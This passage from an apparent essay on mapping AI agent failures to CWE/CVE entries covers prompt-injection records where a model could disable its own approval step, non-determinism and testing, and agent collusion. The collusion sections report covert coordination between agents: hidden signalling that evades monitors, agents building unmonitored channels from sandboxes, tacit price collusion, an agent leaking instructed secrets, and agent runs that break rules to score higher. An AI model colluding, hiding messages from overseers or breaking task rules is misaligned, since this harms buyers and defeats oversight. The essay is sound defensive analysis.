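CWE-1426 has similar problems. In one of its three records, CVE-2025-55074, the agents plugin for the chat platform Mattermost let users find out when others had read a channel. According to the description, the plugin failed to enforce access permissions, which sounds like missing authorization (CWE-862). The description doesn't mention model output. In another, CVE-2025-31363, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data through Mattermost's connection to Jira, a task tracker. According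 to that record, Mattermost didn't restrict which domains the LLM could contact. The fix is a list of permitted domains, as for server-side request forgery (CWE-918).

Workload may be part of the explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record a sharp increase in vulnerability-related work. People who evaluate reports and assign identifiers were the largest group at a CVE Program forum in July 2026.

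### Ordinary mistakes under an AI label

A defensible label can also omit the most useful diagnosis. Vibe-Trading, an open-source trading agent, passed commands from its model to a shell without an approval step, so an attacker could run commands on the user's machine by planting instructions in a web page. Its record, CVE-2026-114107, is labeled only as prompt injection (CWE-1427). But the agent also had a general shell tool (CWE-749), could fetch any web address (CWE-918) and, in the standard installation that vuln.today describes, ran with full administrator rights (CWE-250). A developer could fix all three without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

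Several other records under CWE-1427 involve a safeguard that the model itself could switch off. The Amazon tool whose approval step a crafted prompt could bypass is part of the Strands Agents Tools package. It skipped the step whenever the model set the `non_interactive` parameter to `true`. In October 2026, Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could also disable the masking of passwords and keys in another tool from the same package. MoviePilot, a program whose agent reads web pages and torrent listings, blocked dangerous commands unless the model set `confirm_dangerous=true`.

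CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision, closely matches this mistake. The fix is to put the switch in a setting that only a person can change. Prompt injection was a smaller part of the problem than these records suggest, because the safeguards would have held even against a fully hijacked model if the developers had put the switch there.

Other cases fit CWE-1427 better. OpenHuman, a desktop agent, copied tool names and descriptions from MCP servers word for word into its prompt, so a malicious server could give the model instructions at every step. Its prompt injection filter checked only the user's messages. The developers responded by cleaning and validating the descriptions, which should help, but only partly, as with any free text.

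The OpenHuman, Vibe-Trading and Theia records all describe indirect prompt injection. This shows that publishers use CWE-1427 for indirect attacks, whatever MITRE meant to exclude in its mapping note.

### Which AI flaws get an identifier

Someone has to decide that a flaw deserves a CVE before anyone can choose a label for it. The CVE Program set up an AI working group in 2024 to advise on this decision. The group surveyed its own members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Board's (2025) January minutes.

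According to the CVE Board's minutes, the group published a blog post on 18 February 2025 after comments from its counterpart at CWE. Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, an article from the security company Zafran, summarises the group's early conclusions on prompt injection. A flaw generally shouldn't receive an identifier if an attack merely gets past a detector, but it can if the attack produces a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data or hidden functions.

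Under this rule, finding a wording that the invoice system's filter doesn't recognise wouldn't be enough for a CVE. That seems sensible, since testers can find new wordings indefinitely. The flaw could qualify if the same wording makes the worker reveal a supplier's bank details. But the rule depends on a flaw's consequences, while CWE classifies flaws by cause. If two products make the same mistake in building their prompts, only the one with something valuable to leak will appear in the count.

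By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The CVE Board asked for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a stricter version of this position. It compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that exposes it. NVIDIA would give a model its own CVE only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and if the problem was specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack passes both tests. It makes one exception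 for deliberate poisoning, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in a particular file of weights.

This is a reasonable policy for a register of things that users need to patch. If every model can be jailbroken, an identifier for each one wouldn't help users decide what to do. But it means that the more widespread a learned flaw is, the less likely it is to have a CVE record. The comparison with databases also makes models look more secure than they are, since an LLM has no equivalent of a parameterised query.

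Company policies also keep some vulnerabilities out of the published records. OpenAI says in its *CVE assignment policy* that it will generally not reserve identifiers for server-side issues. Amazon published a record for a flaw in Kiro Web, even though it had already fixed the service and customers didn't need to do anything. The same flaw in a hosted OpenAI product would probably not have received a CVE, so comparing the two companies' totals would partly measure their disclosure policies.

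### Threats that leave no record

A failure is included in these counts only if someone notices it, regards it as a security problem and reports it, and a publisher then gives it an identifier and the right label. If any of these steps doesn't happen, a count can be zero even when failures have occurred.

Shifat and colleagues found no cases of misinformation or system prompt leakage in their sample of 100 advisories, but they warn that the absence may reflect which problems people report. The security company VulnCheck did publish a case of system prompt leakage in November 2026, CVE-2026-126767, in which users could get the chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product, to reveal its hidden instructions.

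Misinformation is much less likely to appear, because a false answer usually breaks no guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same is true of failures between agents. None of the ten highest-numbered records in CIRCL's list describes one agent misleading another, but it's hard to see how such a record would come about. Suppose the checker in the invoice system treats a copied account number as confirmation, and the company loses a payment and rewrites the checker's instructions. With no attacker and no vendor version to patch, nobody would request a CVE, so this could happen every day without producing a record.

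## Is non-determinism a weakness?

Some failures never get a vulnerability record because nobody can reproduce them. A product is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs, or take different actions, for the same input. In the invoice system, the checker might reject a transfer to a wrong account on Monday and release an identical one on Tuesday, even though nobody at the company has changed anything. Whether this is a weakness depends on where the variation comes from and what the developer assumed about it.

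### Where the variation comes from

An LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variation in agents, give the formula in this form:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the checker is given a suspicious transfer and has only three possible tokens: "hold" with a score of 2, "ask" with 1 and "release" with 0.

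| Temperature | hold | ask | release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The scores are the same in each row, but the checker releases the money about twelve times as often at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5.

The program picks each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called a seed. Two runs with the same seed and the same probabilities pick the same tokens, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal point out that some commercial providers let users set a seed but promise only their best effort to repeat the output, because the servers behind the model can change.

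At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually take the token with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, yet outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, but `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order suited to the batch's size. A token's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

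In ordinary LLM use, the computation is repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

Rounding mostly affects borderline decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but very little near 0 or 1. So a checker whose verdict has a probability near 1 will nearly always give the same verdict when rerun.

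Providers can also change the model behind a name without telling anyone. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a study of coding agents, fixed the agents' versions and the models' names but had no record of which build of a model answered. Unlike variation from sampling, the effects of an update last, so the checker might handle one kind of invoice correctly for months and then get it wrong every time.

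Tools and other agents add variation that fixing the random seed can't remove. A database row changes, a website times out, or a person replies late. In the invoice system, the worker might write a supplier's new account number in the shared notes just before or just after the planner reads them. The planner's LLM receives a different prompt in each case, so the system could be non-deterministic even if the LLM is deterministic.

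### How much outputs vary at fixed settings

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but an agent's choice of tool might vary in the same way.

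Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on agents. They ran three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 real software problems. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread noticeably and sometimes increased it. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

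A stable average can hide much of this variation. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt in one of the agent programs. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1, which ran the same set of 32 coding tests five times. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it gave mixed results on 16 of the tests. It passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time.

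These models are weaker than the best current ones, which probably fail less often. But in September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found large variation with newer open models. They ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of different pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the worse one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

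Ten of those 312 runs also broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them. Someone who ran an agent once would probably have missed this behaviour, and keeping the best of many runs could easily have meant choosing one that broke the rules.

### Making inference repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers were all identical. But the change made a test on a smaller model take 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

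Other groups have since tried to make deterministic inference faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running LLMs. In LMSYS's tests, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced one and was about 34% slower on average. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat a sampled answer. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

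The slowdown can be much worse on large models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that fixed-order computation cut throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative method processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the faster standard routines always add in the same order. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the fixed-order method. It suits a busy server with a steady load, and their guarantee doesn't hold if the hardware or low-level software changes.

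When a provider serves mixed traffic, determinism can also slow requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic inference is mostly limited to debugging and verification.

A mode that is called deterministic may also fail to be so. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if, for a given model and installation, the same prompt and sampling state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. They tested the modes that SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, offer for this purpose. vLLM's mode passed every test on one model, Llama 3.1-8B. On another, Gemma 3-4B, both programs' modes failed some tests of every kind. When vLLM divided a prompt into pieces of a different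 size, none of the 90 pairs of scores matched. The tests compared scores, so the generated text may often still have been the same. Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, and proved that it meets their definition, given some assumptions about the compiler and other parts, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

Even perfect determinism guarantees the same output only when the whole prompt is the same. Two invoices from one supplier have different dates and numbers, so a test on the first doesn't establish what the model will do with the second. Determinism also makes bad behaviour repeatable, so a worker that obeys a planted instruction once will obey it whenever it gets the same prompt.

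### What variation does to testing

If runs are independent and a failure has probability p in each, it appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. With 100 runs, the chance is under 10%. The invoice system would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure on a day when it handled 1,000 invoices.

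An attacker who can keep sending invoices benefits from the same arithmetic, because one failure is enough for the attack to succeed, even though the tester has to show that failures are rare.

Non-determinism also makes it harder to check a fix. Suppose a planted instruction works 5% of the time, the developer changes the prompt, and the attack then fails 20 times in a row. That would happen 36% of the time even if the change had done nothing. The tester would need to see 59 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. By contrast, a tester could read the corrected query for the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM and see that the attack no longer worked.

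Running a test a few times is better than running it once, but it can still create false confidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running each task five times and estimating the chance of k successes in a row as p^k, where p is now the chance of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing all five runs, so passing all five doesn't rule out frequent failures.

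The longer a task is, the more likely an agent is to make an error. If an agent takes 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 99% of these tasks without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

These calculations assume that steps and runs are independent, which is often wrong. An agent may notice an error and correct it, so the task can still succeed, or one error may make the next more likely. Runs on the same afternoon probably use the same build of the model, and the tester has to start counting again after an unannounced update. The figure of 3,000 is therefore a rough guide to the testing effort, and the results may not hold next month.

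### The nearest CWE entries

CWE-1434, the entry for badly chosen model settings, only partly covers non-determinism. It includes temperature but not batching, silent updates or the timing of tools. It also concerns how often outputs are wrong or unexpected, which is different from how much they vary. A product's outputs can vary a lot without being wrong, while a coding assistant might suggest the same non-existent package every time. Lowering the temperature does not always help either. In one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature zero, down from 31.4%, and its results were no steadier.

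A race condition (CWE-362) occurs when programs use something shared at the same time without proper coordination, so that the result depends on which acts first. This describes the planner and the worker with their shared notes very well, and the usual remedies apply, such as locking the notes during an update. CWE-367 is more specific and covers a program that checks something and then uses it after it may have changed. It closely matches a case where the checker approves a transfer and the worker then edits the account number before the bank tool reads it. The gap between check and use may be longer than in ordinary software, since an LLM can take several seconds to answer.

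But a single agent that shares nothing can give two different answers to the same question, and a lock won't prevent that. Batching is slightly more like a race because other people's requests affect the result, but the server processes each request correctly and doesn't mix up anyone's data. CWE-362 therefore covers only one source of variation and gets a partial grade.

Reliance on undefined, unspecified or implementation-defined behaviour (CWE-758) fits the problem better. A typical case is a C program that depends on the order in which a compiler evaluates a function's arguments, and so can break when someone changes the compiler. A program that relies on an LLM giving the same output for the same input at a temperature of zero has much the same weakness, because the provider never promised that. Under CWE-758, the weakness is the program's reliance on the behaviour, not the behaviour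 itself.

The remedy transfers less well, because a C programmer can rewrite the line so that the language standard determines the order, but no standard determines a model's answer, however the prompt is worded. CWE-758 therefore gets a partial grade too. The Base entry CWE-474 fits silent updates more closely, since it covers functions whose implementations differ between operating systems and versions. Developers can respond by pinning the model's version, if the provider offers that and actually keeps the build the same.

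MITRE's *CWE-440*, Expected Behavior Violation, applies when a feature "does not perform according to its specification". A developer may expect an LLM to give the same answer each time, but despite the entry's name, a different answer is a violation only if a specification rules it out. If a vendor promises identical scores, as Qin and colleagues' definition requires, a mismatch fits the entry. However, Qin and colleagues say the mismatches they found show the limits of each mode's scope and aren't necessarily bugs.

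CWE-440 is a Base entry, but MITRE lists no mitigations or detection methods for it. Its main example is a hardware register that users can tamper with because of one extra signal in a line of code. Someone worried about an inconsistent checker would learn very little from this entry, so the grade is again partial.

### A property or a weakness?

One view is that non-determinism is a property, like speed, and that the weakness is a design that relies on repeatable behaviour. Plenty of secure software is non-deterministic on purpose. For example, a program that generates encryption keys has to produce a different key each time. Variation also has some value in LLMs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka got reliably better programs by taking the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and in its subtitle calls variability the heartbeat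 of artificial cognition, though it also acknowledges that unintended variation has more than cosmetic effects.

On the other view, non-determinism deserves its own class because it undermines the methods people use to deal with every other weakness. An investigator can't reproduce the failure, a developer can't easily confirm the fix, and an auditor can't infer from one run what the agent did in another. Qin and colleagues note that variation between executions can stop an operator from reproducing a request independently of the server's load at the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that compliance auditing is harder when an agent takes a different sequence of actions each time, even if it reaches the same result.

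CWE-1461, the new hardware entry on mismatches between simulation and implementation, provides some precedent for this because such mismatches also make tests misleading. However, the entry gives designers specific detection methods and mitigations, which would be hard to write for variation in general.

The harms in the second view are real, but most of them can be remedied without removing the variation. An auditor mainly needs to know what happened and doesn't need to reproduce it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full prompt, the model's output, each tool call and its result, and every retry. With that record, an investigator can replay the incident by feeding the stored outputs back into the program. If the invoice system keeps no such record, its weakness is insufficient logging (CWE-778), which would be a problem with a deterministic model too. Checking a fix takes more work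 when the model is non-deterministic, but a developer who adds a rule in ordinary code can test that rule as usual.

### An illustrative entry

To compare the two views, we can draft the entry each would require. Under the second view, the description would be something like "The product gives different outputs for the same input." That is a condition of the product, so it passes the first question in the grading test. But it describes almost every LLM product, including those where the variation is harmless, and a reviewer who found it wouldn't know what to change. The obvious mitigation, deterministic inference, is slow, often unavailable to customers of a hosted model, and doesn't remove variation from tools or timing.

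An entry based on the first view is easier to write. The one below is an illustration that MITRE hasn't published or numbered. It uses two fields that MITRE added in CWE 5.0, one for the dimensions of a weakness and one for technical nuances that readers might miss.

| Field | Text of the illustration |
|---|---|
| Name | Reliance on Repeatable Model Output in a Security Decision |
| Level | Base |
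| Description | The product uses a generative model's output in a security decision, and the decision is safe only if the model always gives the same output for the same input, but the product does not ensure this. |
| Dimensions | Behaviour: reliance. Resource: model output. Property: can differ between identical requests. |
| Technical nuance | Variation alone is not this weakness. A product does not have it if every possible output leads to a safe result. |
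| Parent | CWE-758 |
| Introduction | Design, when a developer adds retries or repeated checks. Operation, when a provider updates the model. |
| Detection | Find each place where a model's answer permits an action, and work out what happens if a second request gets a different answer. Repeat the test and report the number of runs. |
| Mitigations | Store the first decision and reuse it. Enforce exact rules in ordinary code. Send disagreements to a person. |
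| Mapping notes | Consider CWE-1434 for bad settings, CWE-1426 for output that the product should have checked, and CWE-362 for uncoordinated access to shared data. |

A CWE entry also needs an example of bad code. Suppose the developer of the invoice system knows that the checker sometimes times out, and writes a loop that tries again:

```python
for attempt in range(10):
    if checker_approves(transfer):
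        schedule(transfer)
        break
```

The function returns `False` both when the checker times out and when it rejects the transfer. This would be harmless with a deterministic checker, because a transfer it rejected once would fail all ten times. But if the checker wrongly approves a bad transfer 5% of the time, that transfer has a 40% chance of going through in one of the loop's ten attempts.

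The repaired code treats the first answer as final:

```python
decision = first_decision(transfer)
if decision == "approve" and account_matches(transfer):
    schedule(transfer)
else:
    send_to_clerk(transfer)
```

Here the checker is as variable as before, but `first_decision` retries only after a timeout, then stores the checker's answer and returns it for any later request about the same transfer. The second condition compares the account number with the supplier's record, so a wrong approval can't by itself send money to an unknown account.

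This entry would pass all three questions in the grading test. A reviewer can find the loop by reading the code, and the fix doesn't require a better model. The first view therefore holds up much better than the second. But the entry would be narrow, so MITRE might reasonably prefer to add the loop as an example under CWE-758.

It also leaves out rare failures, which probably worry testers most. Suppose the worker deletes a supplier's record once in a thousand runs, and no code depends on the worker behaving the same way each time. Only the developer's decision to release the product after 100 clean tests relied on repeatability, and CWE describes products, not release decisions. The product's weakness is that the worker had permission to delete records at all (CWE-250), and non-determinism explains why nobody noticed it.

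## Can a weakness list describe collusion between agents?

Some failures can happen only with at least two agents. Two agents might keep prices high without discussing them, exchange messages that a monitor can't recognise, approve each other's mistakes, or repeat a false claim until it looks well supported. CWE's definition of a weakness fits these failures poorly because every component may be working as intended.

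Researchers differ on which of these failures count as collusion. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any undesired cooperation between autonomous agents. The broader definition suits pricing better, because a pricing agent's designer may not have set any rule for the agent to break. Under both definitions, the coordination serves the agents, or the goals they seem to pursue, at the expense of people they serve or affect.

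### Two sellers and a high price

Suppose two companies sell the same printer ink online, and each has an LLM agent that sets its price once a day. Each company earns 10 per round if both agents keep prices high, and 6 if both compete. An agent that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15 in that round, but the rival then competes in every later round, so both earn 6 from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds. Let d be the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before. Keeping prices high is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10 / (1 − d). Undercutting is worth 15 now and 6 in each later round. High prices are therefore stable if, for both agents:

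```
10 / (1 − d) ≥ 15 + 6d / (1 − d)
```

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. An agent with d = 0.6 values high prices at 25 and undercutting at 24, so it keeps its price high. With d = 0.5, the values are 20 and 21, so it undercuts.

Neither agent has a bug. Each pursues its owner's long-run profit, reads only public prices and never contacts the other. The harm falls on buyers, who use neither company's software. Economists call this tacit collusion.

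The agents also need to see each other's prices. If one agent checks its rival's price only every other round, the rival can undercut twice before the agent responds, and the condition for the rival becomes d² ≥ 5/9. High prices then last only if the rival is much more patient, with d at least about 0.75.

### LLM sellers in simulated markets

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether LLMs keep prices high without being told to. In each run, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for its next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither knew that its competitor was a computer. The prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority but didn't mention price wars or punishing a rival.

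The experiment used two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other included a statement that undercutting the competitor's price usually increases sales. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, and total profits came close to what a single monopolist would earn. A developer could easily choose the first version without expecting it to affect competition.

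To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about retaliation, which keeps prices high in the ink example, seems to be part of the explanation here too. They report that their main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

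The size of the effect varies between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% were above the competitive price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model with the same logic as the ink example to predict that high prices would be harder to sustain if sellers had unequal patience or data. They tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, using prompts to set how far ahead each agent should look.

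| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The agents set high prices without being told to, although the experimenters did prompt them to be patient, which led to those prices. That prompt is realistic enough, since most companies would ask for long-run profit. The results for four and five sellers suggest that collusion would be less of a problem in crowded markets. Keppo and colleagues say companies started using LLMs for pricing too recently to have produced much public data, so nobody knows how common the effect is outside simulations.

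The program around the model also affects whether agents keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where every buyer chooses the cheaper of two identical products. Agents that set a price every round after reading both sellers' price histories could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that chose a spread of prices every 25 rounds, from a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who examined only the prompt and the model could therefore miss the cause. High prices in this market don't require an LLM. Most conventional learning algorithms ended near the competitive price, but one, UCB, stayed near the maximum when it played against itself.

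*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a more overt case of coordination, which the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 from its simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents without being told to, and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". A monitor could find such a proposal in the agents' messages, but it would have no messages to check if sellers coordinated only by watching each other's prices.

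### Hidden signalling

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Two agents could use it to coordinate even while a monitor reads every word they exchange.

Motwani and colleagues explain why agents might collude secretly without intending to deceive. Suppose an agent's objective rewards investment returns and penalises fraud only if an overseer catches it. If collusion raises returns, secret collusion scores highest, followed by honest behaviour and then open collusion. Training that rewards a high score therefore favours secret collusion.

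In the main test, the collusion was the experimenters' idea. About 26% of the time, pairs of GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages without the overseer noticing. In another test, a GPT-4 agent had inside information about a company and instructions not to share it. It refused to tell a user the information until the experimenters supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer seemed not to have. Although the experimenters provided both the temptation and the means, the agent broke its instructions by sharing the information.

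These results are from 2024, when the models couldn't manage the more advanced methods. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which LLMs with coding tools achieved secure steganography, and experiments in which badly chosen training rewards led to simple hidden signalling without prompting. Paraphrasing every message before delivering it is one countermeasure, but Motwani and colleagues prove that this can't remove every signal, because agents choose what to say as well as how to word it.

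Agents with a private channel can collude without a code. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a channel that the others couldn't read, and compared this team with one that had only a public channel. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates without being told to collude, which they call unprompted collusion.

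That count is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to go either way, 11 or more of 19 would show an advantage about 32% of the time. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the number rose to 15, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. In the unprompted message that Nakamura and colleagues print as an example, one agent suggests that the two avoid duplicating tasks, which looks like ordinary teamwork. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

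Agents can also create their own channels. Rose and colleagues describe a real incident in which agents that OpenAI had confined to sandboxes exploited a flaw in a package manager (a program that installs software) to build unmonitored channels, and coordinated attacks on third parties through them. CWE can describe such a flaw, and fixing it would have closed that route, but CWE has no entry for agents coordinating attacks.

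### Detecting collusion

Hidden signals may leave nothing suspicious in a transcript, so researchers have started examining models' internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game where agents secretly signalled information about the cards. On each of four models, the best method separated colluding from honest runs almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

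The experimenters had arranged the collusion in those tests. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes in other researchers' simulations, where collusion emerged without instructions, but the probes worked only partly. In one simulation, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A monitor that reads transcripts would miss nearly all such cases, and probes trained on instructed collusion would miss some of them.

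In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) developed a method that detects collusion without labelled examples. It kept 85% of the trained probes' advantage over chance, so if chance is 0.50 and a probe scored 0.90, this method would score about 0.84. In 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, it correctly divided the agents into two groups, though it couldn't always tell which group was colluding.

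Both methods require access to a model's internal activity. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have this access, so most developers couldn't yet follow a CWE entry that recommended either method.

### Agreement without independence

Agents can also fail together without seeking any advantage. Suppose the worker in the invoice system gets the account number wrong on 10% of invoices, and the checker misses 10% of wrong numbers in tests. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of payments go to the wrong account. But if both agents use the same model, an invoice layout that confuses one will probably confuse the other. If the checker misses 60% of the errors the worker actually makes, 6% of payments go to the wrong account, although each agent's test results are unchanged.

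*Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) warns that LLM judges are prone to biases similar to those of the agents they judge, and can reinforce those agents' errors. It also warns that false information can gain credibility through repeated validation, and that agents with the right answer may abandon it to agree with a wrong consensus. The paper reviews other people's research to argue for a different way of designing these systems, so it doesn't establish how often these problems occur.

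A false claim seems more credible when agents mistake copies of it for independent evidence. Suppose a supplier has an old account and a new one, and each source names the right one 80% of the time. If three independent sources agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If the planner and the checker both copied the account number from the worker, all three still agree, but they are right only 80% of the time.

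Nakamura and colleagues tested how planted claims spread among GPT-4.1-mini agents that were scheduling meetings. They instructed several agents to repeat the same falsehood about a colleague, such as that he was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, while the quality of the schedule suffered less. Because the researchers planted both the claim and its repetition, the result doesn't show how often honest mistakes spread this way.

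### Why chains and composites don't fit

Some taxonomies of AI failures list collusion by name, but a name doesn't tell a developer what to change. The three questions about cause, entry and advice give these grades:

| Failure | Nearest entry | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep prices high without communicating | None | None | Seeking long-run profit isn't a mistake |
| Agents hide signals in ordinary messages | CWE-514, covert channel | Partial | The agents need the channel that carries the signals |
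| A checker has the same blind spots as the worker | CWE-654, reliance on a single factor in a security decision | Partial | The advice is to add checks, but extra checks may fail together |
| A false claim gains credence as agents repeat it | None | None | No entry covers mistaking copies for independent evidence |

CWE has two ways to combine weaknesses, but neither improves the grades of the failures without an entry. A chain, one of the two, has to start with a weakness. In the ink example, the possible starting points are that each agent seeks long-run profit, reads its rival's prices and responds to them. None of these is a mistake, and a competent human manager would do all three.

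A composite looks more promising. Fixing one part of symlink following removes most of the risk, and making either ink seller's agent short-sighted similarly ends the high prices. One part of symlink following, a predictable file name, is usually harmless by itself, so someone could argue that an agent's patience might also count as a weakness.

A developer can easily use an unpredictable file name, but a company that makes its agent short-sighted gives up the long-run profit it wanted the agent for. MITRE could allow composites to include parts that aren't weaknesses, but an entry would then list several normal features without giving a developer a reason to change any particular one.

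Research on misuse also suggests that testing agents separately isn't enough. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compared 13 ways of arranging agents, using harmful requests from a malicious user. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. When a coordinating agent split each task between two specialists, the same model completed 38%, probably because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking part. A group of four agents that could all see the whole task completed 7%.

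This was misuse, not collusion, because the agents had no shared aim of their own. Better-trained models also resisted the misuse, and GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the browser tasks. How the agents were arranged still made a large difference for weaker models, and no arrangement was safest everywhere. In code-writing tasks, GPT-4o agents working one after another completed 42.5% of harmful requests, compared with 9.4% for a single agent. Even if every agent refuses harmful requests on its own, a developer can't conclude that the system will refuse them.

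### The system as the product

One reply to the argument about chains is that the fault lies in the design of the whole system. The company that built the invoice system chose the model, the shared notes and the evidence the checker receives. If the whole system counts as the product, those choices are part of its design, and CWE includes design mistakes.

For example, the program might contain these lines:

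```python
report = worker.process(invoice)
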